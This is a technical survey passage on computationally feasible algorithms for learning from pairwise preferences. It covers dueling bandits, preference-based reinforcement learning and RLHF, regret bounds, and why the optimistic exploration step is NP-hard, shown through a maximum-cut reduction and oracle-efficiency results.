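# Computationally Feasible Algorithms for Learning from Preferences with General Reward Classes

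## Learning from comparisons with a general class of reward functions

Preference-based learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns what to do from comparisons between pairs of options instead of numerical scores. People often struggle to score a restaurant, a robot's movement or a paragraph of text, but can say fairly reliably which of two they like better. Search engines, recommendation services and robotics projects have used such comparisons. Developers of large language models also use them, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates two answers to a prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable.

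Theoretical work mostly concerns how many comparisons an algorithm needs before its choices are nearly as good as the best available. That number depends on what the algorithm assumes about how an option's quality relates to its description. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, note that most earlier work took quality to be a linear function of known features, or a function from a kernel class (functions built from a fixed measure of similarity). Results for a general class drop these restrictions. The algorithm gets an arbitrary set of candidate functions, such as all those a neural network can compute, and the theorems depend only on how large and complicated that set is. However, the best-known algorithms of this kind optimize over all the candidates consistent with the data, which is infeasible in practice for a neural network.

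### The two settings

In each round of the contextual problem, known as the contextual dueling bandit, the learning algorithm (the "learner") sees a context, picks two actions from a list, and then learns only which of the two won. In the version studied in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021), the outcome is partly random, so the same pair in the same context may produce a different winner another time. The learner never finds out how good either action was in absolute terms, or how a third would have fared. For a search engine, the context is the user's query, the actions are two rankings of the results, and the user's clicks determine which one wins.

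A language model fits this description if a whole response counts as one action. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formulates RLHF this way. The prompt is the context, the response is the action, and the model is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A guarantee that worsens in proportion to the number of actions is useless here, so a useful one has to rely on whatever structure the function class has.

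In the multi-step problem, an action affects what comes next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the learner takes an action in some state and a new state follows with a probability that depends on both. A sequence of H such steps is a trajectory. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, describe a learner that chooses two policies in each round, runs each from the same starting state, and obtains two trajectories. It may then ask which trajectory is better, or skip the question. This is harder than the contextual problem because the learner receives only one bit of feedback on whole trajectories and cannot tell from it which step made the difference. The learner also cannot simply pick which trajectories to compare. It has to reach them by acting in the environment, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025)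 point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Language models fit this setting too. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the first state, each token as an action, the prompt plus the tokens so far as each later state, and the finished response as the trajectory. The transitions are deterministic, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

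### Two models of the judge

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the usual assumption about where the comparisons come from. Every action a in context x has a hidden reward r⋆(x, a), and

P(a beats b in context x) = σ(r⋆(x, a) − r⋆(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. With equal rewards, each action has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better action a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. The formula for trajectories is the same, with the total reward of each trajectory in place of r⋆(x, a). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard reward model for language models from this formula. Only the gap matters, so comparisons can determine the rewards at best up to an added constant. The model also rules out cycles. If A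 usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C.

Real judges' preferences may not fit any reward function. Suppose that a third of the judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these preferences. The general preference model allows for such cases by giving a win probability P(x, a, b) for every pair directly, requiring only that P(x, a, b) + P(x, b, a) = 1. It contains the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

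There may then be no best action. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) therefore aims for the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Such a policy always exists. In the example, it picks each of the three answers with probability one third.

### Fitting the data and keeping score

The learner chooses from a function class, which is a set of candidate reward functions (or preference functions, in the general model). Nearly every theorem in the area assumes realizability, meaning that the true function belongs to this class. Nobody can verify this assumption for human preferences, and a later section covers what happens when it fails.

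The usual estimate is the maximum likelihood fit, the candidate under which the observed outcomes were most probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model it minimizes

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

where the sum runs over all past comparisons. If r is linear in known features, this is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently. With a neural network the formula stays the same and developers minimize it by gradient descent, but they have no general assurance of reaching the lowest point.

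The function that best fits limited data is probably wrong somewhere, so many algorithms also keep track of the others that fit nearly as well. Together they form the confidence set, or version space, which contains every r with L(r) ≤ L(r̂) + w, where r̂ is the maximum likelihood fit and w is a tolerance. With a suitable w, the true function stays in the set through all rounds with high probability. For a finite class of N functions, Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a tolerance that grows as log(N/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure, so a class a million times larger adds only about 14 to the logarithm.

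Large classes therefore need little data, at least by this measure, but learning with them can take a great deal of computing time. Optimistic algorithms, the subject of the next section, act on the most favourable function in the confidence set. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) describe this step for learners that observe costs directly, and note that the joint search over functions and actions is difficult without further assumptions.

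Most guarantees depend on another measure of complexity, the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, two candidate functions can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but disagree greatly on that one. For linear functions of d features, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. But according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it is exponentially large for a single ReLU neuron, one of the simplest building blocks of a neural network.

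Performance itself is a matter of regret, the total shortfall of the learner's choices against the best ones. In the contextual problem it is

Regret(T) = Σ [2 r⋆(x, best action) − r⋆(x, a) − r⋆(x, b)],

where the sum runs over T rounds and a and b are the two chosen actions. Both choices count, and some authors halve the total. In the multi-step problem the expected total rewards of the policies take the place of r⋆. Under the general preference model there are no rewards to add up, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, count how far the best policy's chance of beating each chosen policy exceeds one half. A typical guarantee is regret in proportion to √T. The average shortfall per round then shrinks as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds makes it ten times smaller.

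### Why near-certain comparisons carry little information

The logistic function is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Suppose two candidate reward functions both rank a above b, one with a gap of 8 and the other with a gap of 10. They predict that a wins 99.966% and 99.995% of the time, or loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and once in 22,000. After a thousand comparisons, a will most likely have won every time, whichever candidate is right. Gaps of 0 and 2 also differ by 2, but the predictions are 50% and 88%, which a few dozen comparisons will usually tell apart.

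Theorems express this difficulty through a factor κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. The slope at a gap of z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which equals 1/(2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)). It is 1/4 at z = 0 and falls off exponentially on either side. If each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, the gap between two trajectories lies between −H and H, and so, as Wu and Sun calculate,

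κ = 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H).

κ is about 5 at H = 1, 150 at H = 5 and 22,000 at H = 10. A single-step problem with rewards between −5 and 5 has the same κ as a ten-step problem, because its rewards can also differ by 10.

A small error in a predicted win probability can correspond to an error in reward up to κ times as large. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential terms in earlier guarantees for RLHF to this conversion from probability error to reward error. They argue that it is also a problem in practice, since a question with a unique correct solution produces comparisons that one answer almost always wins. Rescaling the rewards does not avoid the problem, because the Bradley–Terry model ties differences in reward to win probabilities. If one answer beats another 99.995% of the time, their rewards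 must differ by about 10.

Wang and colleagues show that in the extreme case of a judge who never makes a mistake, the best policy can be impossible to identify, however many comparisons the learner collects. Such a judge reveals only how the outcomes rank. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not settle whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C, and a choice between policies with random outcomes can depend on this. Some noise in the judgments is useful because how often the judge picks the worse outcome gives information about how much worse it is.

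More recent analyses reduce the problem, though I don't think they settle it. For general classes, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues both prove guarantees in which the worst-case slope affects only a lower-order term, not the leading √T term. This is possible because once both of the learner's choices are close to the best, their rewards are close to each other, and the slope there is near its maximum of 1/4.

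The lower-order term can be the larger one for a very long time. In Ben Yahmed and colleagues' bound for linear rewards, with ten features and κ at 22,000, it is larger until about a trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Three costs and one question

An algorithm for these problems can be inefficient in three ways. It may need many comparisons before its choices are good, which regret measures, it may need a lot of computing time to decide what to try next, and it may ask people too many questions. The number of human queries can be much smaller than the number of rounds, because a learner may generate a pair of trajectories without asking anyone to compare them. This matters because a simulator can produce a million trajectories overnight, far more than a team of annotators could judge in that time. Wu and Sun mention that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with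 RLHF, used only about 30,000 items of human feedback. Their own algorithm asks for a comparison only when plausible reward functions disagree about the pair.

Statistically efficient algorithms have often required prohibitive computing time. According to Saha and Krishnamurthy, when Dudík and colleagues formulated the contextual dueling problem in 2015, they offered an intractable algorithm with optimal regret and a computationally efficient one with regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. In the multi-step problem, according to Wu and Sun, several algorithms with good regret are intractable even in the tabular case, where the states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

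Theorists usually state computational claims in terms of an oracle, a subroutine assumed to solve some standard problem, whose computation they do not count. An online regression oracle predicts outcomes one at a time, with a total squared error close to that of the best function in the class. A planning oracle takes a reward function and returns a near-optimal policy for it. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) sets a sensible standard for assuming an oracle: it should have a reasonable approximation in practice and an efficient exact version in simple cases, such as tabular and linear ones.

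The choice of oracle matters because assuming a strong one can hide the main computational difficulty. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) defines a constrained planning oracle, which plans over all models whose loss is below a threshold. An algorithm that assumes this oracle leaves the search through the confidence set to it. Regression is a weaker assumption, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as well suited to gradient-based methods even for deep networks, where provable guarantees may be missing.

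The question, then, is which guarantees survive when every step must be something a computer can run, and in practice something that gradient training can do. Researchers have responded in five ways:

- Accept optimism as a statistical benchmark, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do when they prove how few comparisons suffice in principle and leave efficient computation for general classes open.
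- Reduce the problem to regression or planning, so that an online regression oracle (Saha and Krishnamurthy) or an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (Wang and colleagues) does most of the work.
- Explore by random sampling, as Wu and Sun and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do by drawing a plausible reward function at random and acting as if it were true.
- Move the optimism into a differentiable loss, as Xie and colleagues do by adding one term to a standard training objective for language models.
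- Rely on the starting model and add no exploration, an approach for which Wu and colleagues prove guarantees when a penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and which *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) develops without dependence on the eluder dimension.

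## The optimistic approach and the guarantees it proves

Researchers who take the optimistic approach first ask how much data a learner needs if its computing time is unlimited, and address computation later. The answer is a benchmark for practical algorithms. For example, if an unlimited learner can achieve regret of order √K over K episodes and a faster algorithm has regret of order K^(2/3), the comparison shows how much regret the faster algorithm adds in exchange for speed. Research on learning from numerical rewards often separates the two questions in the same way. According to *Maximize to Explore* (2023), most methods for general classes in that setting require either constrained optimization over the functions that fit the data or samples from a complicated posterior distribution.

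Standard reinforcement learning estimates how good a state is with a Bellman update, which adds the reward just received to the estimated value of the next state. A learner that sees only preferences cannot use this update because it never sees a reward, as *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) points out. The best policy may also depend on everything that has happened so far, not just the current state, because the judge compares whole trajectories. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and colleagues therefore work directly with policies.

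### Preference-based Optimistic Planning, line by line

Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), takes as input a class of candidate transition models, which give the probability of each next state, and a class of candidate preference functions, where f(τ₁, τ₂) is the probability that trajectory τ₁ beats trajectory τ₂. PbOP also assumes that some policy π⋆ wins at least half the time against every other policy. If policies may be randomized, π⋆ is the von Neumann winner.

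Each episode begins with two least-squares fits. The preference estimate f̂ minimizes Σ (f(τ₁, τ₂) − o)² over past comparisons, where o is 1 if τ₁ won and 0 if it lost. The transition fit requires a numerical target, so PbOP gives every possible next state a score V between 0 and 1 and fits the expected score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V would be the current estimate of the state's value. PbOP has no rewards from which to build that estimate, so it uses the scores whose expected values differ most across the plausible transition models.

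The algorithm forms a confidence set around each estimate. The set for preferences contains every function f with Σ (f̂(τ₁, τ₂) − f(τ₁, τ₂))² ≤ β, where β is a tolerance. The preference bonus b(τ₁, τ₂) is the largest difference between any two of these functions' values at (τ₁, τ₂). If their values for τ₁'s chance of winning range from 60% to 65%, the bonus is 0.05. The transition bonus for a state and action is the largest difference in expected score between any two transition models in their confidence set, and c(τ) is the sum of these bonuses along the trajectory τ.

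PbOP next finds the policies that might still be optimal. A policy π stays in this set, S, if for every rival policy π₀

E[f̂(τ, τ₀) + b(τ, τ₀) + c(τ) + c(τ₀)] ≥ 1/2,

where τ and τ₀ come from simulating π and π₀ in the estimated transition model. A policy with an estimated 45% chance against some rival survives that test as long as the expected bonuses add up to at least 0.05. From S, the algorithm picks the two policies with the largest expected total bonus, runs both, and asks which trajectory is better.

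Most of these lines hide an optimization problem:

| Line of PbOP | Hidden problem | Set searched |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the preferences | Least squares | All candidate preference functions |
| Fit the transitions | Least squares on the scores V | All candidate transition models |
| Form the confidence sets | None until a later line searches them | None |
| Compute the preference bonus | Maximize the disagreement, once for each pair of trajectories | All pairs of plausible preference functions |
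| Compute the transition bonus | Maximize the difference in expected score, once for each state and action | All pairs of plausible transition models and all scores V |
| Find the policies that might be optimal | For each policy, find the rival against which it does worst | All pairs of history-dependent policies |
| Choose the pair | Maximize the expected total bonus | All pairs of policies in S |
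| Run both and ask for a comparison | None | None |

The problems are also nested. Choosing the pair requires S, S depends on the bonus for every pair of trajectories that the policies might produce, and each bonus is itself a constrained maximization over functions. Even a tiny problem has an enormous number of policies. With ten states, two actions and five steps from a fixed start, there are about 168,000 possible histories. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions after each history, so there are about 10^50,700 such policies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient and attribute this to the history-dependent feedback.

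### What the regret bound contains

With probability at least 1 − δ, PbOP's regret over K episodes of H steps is at most

Õ(√(d_p H K log(N_p/δ)) + √(d_f K log(N_f/δ))),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of learning the transitions and the second the price of learning the preferences. Each d is the eluder dimension of the class in question. Each N is its covering number, which is how many functions it takes to have one within 1/K of every function in the class. Chen and colleagues abbreviate the bound to poly(dH)√K, with d standing for all four quantities. The number of states and actions does not appear, so the bound can be useful in problems too large to list in a table.

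For linear classes, the regret bound is nearly the best possible. When the win probability is linear in d_f known features and the transition probabilities are linear in d_p, the bound is of order d_p√(HK) + d_f√K. Chen and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order d_p√K + d_f√K on some problem of this kind. They suspect that the extra factor of √H in their upper bound comes from a loose step in its proof.

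The lower bound comes from a reduction from a problem in which the learner gets a yes or a no after each trajectory. Any preference algorithm can be used on this problem. The learner runs the two policies the algorithm proposes and, if exactly one trajectory gets a yes, reports that one to the algorithm as the winner. Otherwise, the learner flips a coin to choose the winner. A preference algorithm with too little regret would then achieve less regret than is known to be possible with yes-or-no feedback.

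"Linear" here excludes the Bradley–Terry model, whose win probabilities are a logistic function of the features. For that model, Chen and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of κ/4, the ratio of the logistic function's steepest slope to its flattest. With κ at 22,000 and ten features, the preference term is about √(3 billion × K), ignoring constants and logarithms. PbOP measures regret in win probability, so total regret over K episodes cannot exceed K, and the theorem's bound is uninformative until K reaches about three billion.

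### Why the proof needs optimism

Suppose a learner sees rewards directly and always takes the action that looks best under its best-fitting reward function. Bounding its regret requires bounding that function's error at the truly best action. If the learner has never tried that action, the data may contain no information about its reward, and a learner that wrongly predicts a low reward may never try it.

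An optimistic learner avoids this problem. Let r̃ be the most favourable function in its confidence set, and split the regret of one round into two parts:

r⋆(best) − r⋆(chosen) = [r⋆(best) − r̃(chosen)] + [r̃(chosen) − r⋆(chosen)].

The first bracket is at most zero because the learner maximized over every action and every function in the confidence set, including the true function at the best action. That leaves the second bracket, which concerns the action the learner is about to try and will therefore learn about.

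Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the argument has to change slightly. The neatest version comes from GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues for the single-step problem. It picks the pair (a, b) that maximizes r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b), where r̂ is the maximum likelihood fit and ω(a, b) is the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the reward gap between a and b. Let a⋆ be the best action. The pair (a⋆, a) was also available and cannot have scored higher, so

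r̂(a⋆) + ω(a⋆, a) ≤ r̂(b) + ω(a, b).

As the true function is in the confidence set, r⋆(a⋆) − r⋆(a) is at most r̂(a⋆) − r̂(a) + ω(a⋆, a), and therefore at most r̂(b) − r̂(a) + ω(a, b). The same reasoning with a and b exchanged shows that r⋆(a⋆) − r⋆(b) is at most r̂(a) − r̂(b) + ω(a, b). When the two inequalities are added, the estimated rewards cancel:

2r⋆(a⋆) − r⋆(a) − r⋆(b) ≤ 2ω(a, b).

The regret of the round is thus at most twice the disagreement about the pair that the judge is about to compare.

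PbOP reaches a similar inequality through its set S, which keeps the policies whose estimated win rate plus bonuses is at least 1/2 against every rival. The best policy π⋆ stays in S because its true win rate is at least 1/2 against every rival, and its estimated win rate plus bonuses is at least as high as its true win rate. Each policy that PbOP runs is also in S, so its estimated win rate against π⋆ plus the bonuses is at least 1/2. Its true win rate against π⋆ is then below 1/2 by at most twice the total bonus for that policy paired with π⋆. PbOP runs the pair in S with the largest bonus, so the bonus of that pair is at least as large as the bonus of the policy paired with π⋆.

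The eluder dimension then bounds the sum of the bonuses, because a class with a small eluder dimension can produce only a limited number of large bonuses.

The proof also shows that if GINOP's chosen pair scores ε less than the maximum, each of the two inequalities gets worse by ε, and the regret bound for that round grows by 2ε. If the optimizer falls short by a fixed amount every round, the total regret bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds K instead of √K.

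### Easier versions of the search

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, had already used the same steps under stronger assumptions. They assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the score of each trajectory linear in d known features. Fitting the scores is then logistic regression, and the confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate. The uncertainty about a pair has an explicit formula that uses only the difference in features and a d × d matrix built from past data. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to search over functions, but it still has to find every history-dependent policy that no other policy clearly beats, and then the most uncertain pair among them.

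According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' summary, Pacchiano and colleagues obtain regret of order κd√T over T episodes when the transitions are known. When the transitions are unknown, the bound also grows with the number of states and actions, because the algorithm estimates the transitions separately for each state-action pair. Chen and colleagues' main advance was a bound that depends on the complexity of a function class instead of these counts.

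The search over policies becomes simple if each prompt comes with a short list of responses. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, with a learner that chooses both the prompt and the two responses. Its algorithm for general preference functions, APO-Gen, uses the same least-squares fit and the same kind of bonus as PbOP. For each prompt, it deletes any response that loses to another surviving response even after adding the bonus, and it drops the prompt once only one response is left. It then requests a comparison for the prompt and pair with the largest bonus. After T comparisons, the surviving responses fall short of the best by at most order √(d log(N)/T) in win probability, even on the worst prompt. Here d and N are again the eluder dimension and covering number.

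APO-Gen still has to search over functions. With 1,000 prompts and ten responses to each, it may have to solve 45,000 constrained maximizations before its first query, one for every pair of responses to the same prompt. In their experiments, Das and colleagues instead used a linear method with a matrix formula for the uncertainty. Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP with 30 actions, which gives only 435 pairs.

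The linear method, APO, also has a proof that needs no optimism during data collection. APO always collects feedback on the most uncertain prompt and pair of responses, regardless of their estimated rewards, and chooses the responses with the highest estimates only at the end. That final choice makes one term in the proof zero or negative, because the best response cannot have a higher estimate than the chosen one. The remaining error concerns a pair that was never more uncertain than the one APO collected feedback on. This strategy works because Das and colleagues judge only the final policy. A learner penalized for every poor response during data collection cannot explore so freely.

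Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all prompts but one give the same information, and a model that fits them perfectly gets the last one backwards. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, the learner has at least a 98% chance of making this mistake. But the result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt, since the loss averaged over all 10,000 would be very small.

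### A general bound from Q-learning

*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2026) presents a √T regret bound for multi-step preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) with general function classes. Its algorithm is Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ). Q-learning estimates the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. Unlike PbOP, it normally needs no class of transition models.

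The bound depends on a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which accounts for both the length of the trajectories and the use of comparisons. When rewards and transitions are linear in d features, this measure is of order dH and the regret is of order

dH√T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ).

Mao and colleagues call κ a problem-dependent constant. Since the bound contains 1/κ, κ is probably the smallest slope of the logistic function, in which case 1/κ is the exponentially large factor that other papers write as κ. With ten steps (H = 10), 1/κ would be about 22,000, while H^(3/2) is about 32. The bound also recovers the best known rates for dueling bandits and for learning from a single numerical score per trajectory.

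Any such algorithm can execute its policies and collect comparisons, and gradient training can fit a Q-function at least approximately, but it is doubtful that the algorithm can feasibly compute what to explore. Mao and colleagues describe RTPQ as "simple and provably efficient", but efficiency in this literature often refers only to how much data an algorithm needs. Chen and colleagues also use "provably efficient" in their title, though they concede that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. The RTPQ abstract gives a regret bound but no running time, so it is safest to treat the result as a statistical benchmark unless an implementation shows that the exploration step avoids searching a confidence set.

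## Why the optimistic step is hard to compute

The optimistic step can be intractable even when the environment is small, its transitions are known and the reward is linear. Suppose each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d known features and a reward of θ⋆ · φ(s, a), where the vector θ⋆ is unknown. Let φ(π) be the expected sum of the feature vectors under policy π, so that the policy's expected total reward is θ⋆ · φ(π). After some comparisons, the learner has an estimate θ̂ of θ⋆ and an ellipsoid of plausible vectors around it.

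Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write out what an optimistic learner would do next. It compares a new policy with a fixed one, π′, typically the policy from the previous round. It looks for the policy whose advantage over π′ is largest under the most favourable vector in the ellipsoid. The maximization over vectors has an explicit solution, which leaves

maximize over π: θ̂ · φ(π) + β‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖.

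Here β sets the size of the ellipsoid, and the norm gives more weight to directions that past comparisons have covered poorly.

Optimizing the first term alone is an ordinary planning problem. Dynamic programming solves it by finding the best action in every state at the last step and then working backwards. With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes about S²AH operations.

The norm makes the problem much harder. A policy affects both terms only through its state-action distribution, which is how often it takes each action in each state on average. The achievable distributions form a convex set whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The learner has to maximize the norm, which is convex. Minimizing a convex function over such a set is easy because every local minimum is a global one, but the maximum is at a corner, and many other corners may be local maxima. The ten-state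 problem from the previous section has up to about 10^15 deterministic policies, even counting only those that depend on just the current state and step.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, met this obstacle in a related problem, where the learner sees each trajectory's total reward as a number. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order SAH√K over K episodes when the transitions are known, but each episode requires maximizing an estimated value plus a norm. They note that maximizing a convex function is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known for the general problem, and that dynamic programming does not apply because the norm is not linear in the state-action distribution.

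Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite Efroni and colleagues' paper as having shown that the step is intractable even in tabular environments. The paper's argument is weaker, since it relies on a general theorem about convex maximization that doesn't specifically address the distributions policies can achieve. A small example shows that these distributions are not an easy special case.

### A choice of sign at every step

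Suppose an environment has H steps, with a single state at each step. At step h, the agent picks a sign s_h ∈ {−1, +1} and adds s_h v_h to a running total of features, where v_h is a known vector. The final total is x = Σ s_h v_h.

Under a linear reward θ, the value of these choices is Σ s_h (θ · v_h). The best sign at step h is the sign of θ · v_h, whatever the agent does at the other steps, so the problem splits into H separate decisions. The squared length of the total does not split this way:

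‖x‖² = Σ ‖v_h‖² + 2 Σ s_g s_h (v_g · v_h), where the second sum runs over all pairs of steps g < h.

Suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that they sum to zero, and the agent picks a sign for each in turn. If it picks the same sign three times, the total has length 0. Every other choice gives length 2, as in v₁ + v₂ − v₃ = −2v₃. To get length 2, the agent has to pick minus after two pluses and plus after two minuses. Dynamic programming would have to settle the last action first, but the best last action here depends on the earlier ones.

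With more vectors, the same environment contains the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let each vertex be a step and each edge a feature. Give every edge an arbitrary direction, and let v_h have +1 for each edge that starts at vertex h, −1 for each edge that ends there, and 0 elsewhere. If the two ends of an edge get the same sign, their contributions to that feature cancel. If they get opposite signs, the feature equals 2 or −2. Therefore

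‖x‖² = 4 × (number of edges between the two groups),

and finding the longest total means finding the maximum cut, which is NP-hard. The three vectors at 120 degrees are the case of a triangle, rescaled to unit length. At most two of a triangle's three edges can run between the groups.

An optimistic learner can face this problem in its first round. Before it has any data, the estimate θ̂ is zero and the norm is ordinary length up to a constant. If π′ picks its signs at random, φ(π′) is zero, so only the length of φ(π) matters. A learner that chooses both policies to be as different as possible faces the same problem, because the best pair has opposite signs at every step and the difference is twice as long as φ(π). PbOP, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, also has to solve this problem to choose its first pair if the win probabilities are linear and the candidate vectors θ fill a ball.

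In Efroni and colleagues' tabular version, each state-action pair is its own feature, and the first round is easy, but the optimistic step becomes hard again once there is data. Suppose past trajectories were balanced, except that the two ends of each edge got the same sign slightly more often than opposite signs. The least explored policies are then those that give opposite signs to the ends of as many edges as possible, so finding one is again the maximum cut problem.

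An obvious heuristic alternates between two easy problems, planning for a fixed θ and finding the most favourable θ for the resulting policy, but it can get stuck. In a path of four vertices, the signs +, −, −, + separate the ends of two of the three edges. Planning for the θ most favourable to these signs gives the same signs again, so the heuristic stops there and never finds +, −, +, −, which separates the ends of all three edges.

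### What makes the linear case manageable

The problem is only hard if the number of features can grow. With 100 steps and two features, there are 2^100 possible choices of signs, but at most 200 of them can produce the longest total. The learner can find them by rotating θ through a full circle and noting the best signs for each direction. The best signs change only when θ is perpendicular to one of the 100 vectors, which happens twice for each vector. For d features, the number of candidates grows roughly as H^(d−1), which is polynomial for any fixed d, but with ten features and 100 steps there are about four trillion candidates.

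A learner can also avoid the problem by replacing the ellipsoid with a larger set with flat faces and only 2d corners, which makes it slightly too optimistic. The most favourable vector is then always at a corner, so the learner solves 2d ordinary planning problems and keeps the best answer. Dani, Hayes and Kakade used such a set for linear bandits in 2008. The corners are √d times as far from the centre as the edge of the ellipsoid, measured in the ellipsoid's norm, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

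Efroni and colleagues use a different method, with a similar increase in regret. They add random noise to the estimated reward and solve one planning problem per episode, which gives regret of order (SA)^(3/2) H√K when the transitions are known. With ten states and two actions, this bound is about 4.5 times the optimistic one. So for linear rewards, making the computation feasible adds a moderate amount of regret.

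Researchers have also looked for action sets on which the exact step is feasible. Zhang (2025), in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization*, gives a method for ellipsoids. No efficient algorithm exists for ℓp balls with p > 2, whose shape is between a sphere and a cube, unless P = NP. As p grows, these balls approach a cube, whose corners are the sign choices above. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a similar pattern for bandits in which each hypothesis only partly specifies the outcomes and an adversary decides the rest. They give a polynomial-time learner with √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, when the actions and outcomes form balls, and prove that several small generalizations are NP-hard. Other papers still assume an oracle that returns the exact optimistic action, including *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*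 (2026).

### An optimistic algorithm that standard oracles cannot run

These shortcuts depend on a limited number of feature directions. For a general function class, the confidence set may not have a simple shape that can be enclosed, and the learner must search over functions and policies together.

In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) analyse this search for OLIVE, an optimistic algorithm published in 2017. OLIVE is for environments in which each observation may be complicated, such as an image, but depends on one of a small number of hidden states. In each round, it considers pairs of a value function and a policy. It discards every pair whose values differ on average from their own Bellman updates on at least one earlier dataset. It then chooses the remaining pair with the highest predicted total reward.

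Dann and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, OLIVE cannot make this choice with a polynomial number of calls to three standard oracles, even if it is given the exact value of every average. One oracle finds the policy with the lowest classification cost on a dataset, one solves linear programs over value functions, and one performs least-squares regression.

The proof uses tabular environments, where all three oracles run in polynomial time. For example, the classification oracle adds up the costs of each action in each state and picks the action with the lowest total. But OLIVE's choice is NP-hard to compute even in a tabular environment, so an algorithm that computed it with polynomially many oracle calls would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

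This result rules out one algorithm but doesn't show that the learning problem is hard, because tabular environments have well-known efficient algorithms, many of which use a different kind of optimism. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, distinguish global optimism, which searches a confidence set, from local optimism, which adds a bonus to the reward of rarely visited states and then plans as usual. Local optimism takes little compute, but its guarantees require the class of value functions to accommodate the bonuses.

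Preferences over whole trajectories create a further problem for local bonuses. In the sign example, the information depends on how the steps combine, but +v_h and −v_h have the same length, so a bonus based on the length of each step's features is the same for every policy.

Dann and colleagues also give an algorithm, VALOR, which can run using the standard oracles if the hidden states change deterministically. It first estimates the values of later states, then holds them fixed while it improves the policy, which avoids optimizing over policies and value functions jointly. VALOR needs on the order of M³H⁸K/ε⁵ trajectories to come within ε of the best policy, where M is the number of hidden states per step, H is the number of steps and K is the number of actions. This bound is polynomial but far from practical. With ten hidden states per step, ten steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, it is 2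 × 10^16 trajectories, before constants and logarithms.

### Problems that are hard for every algorithm

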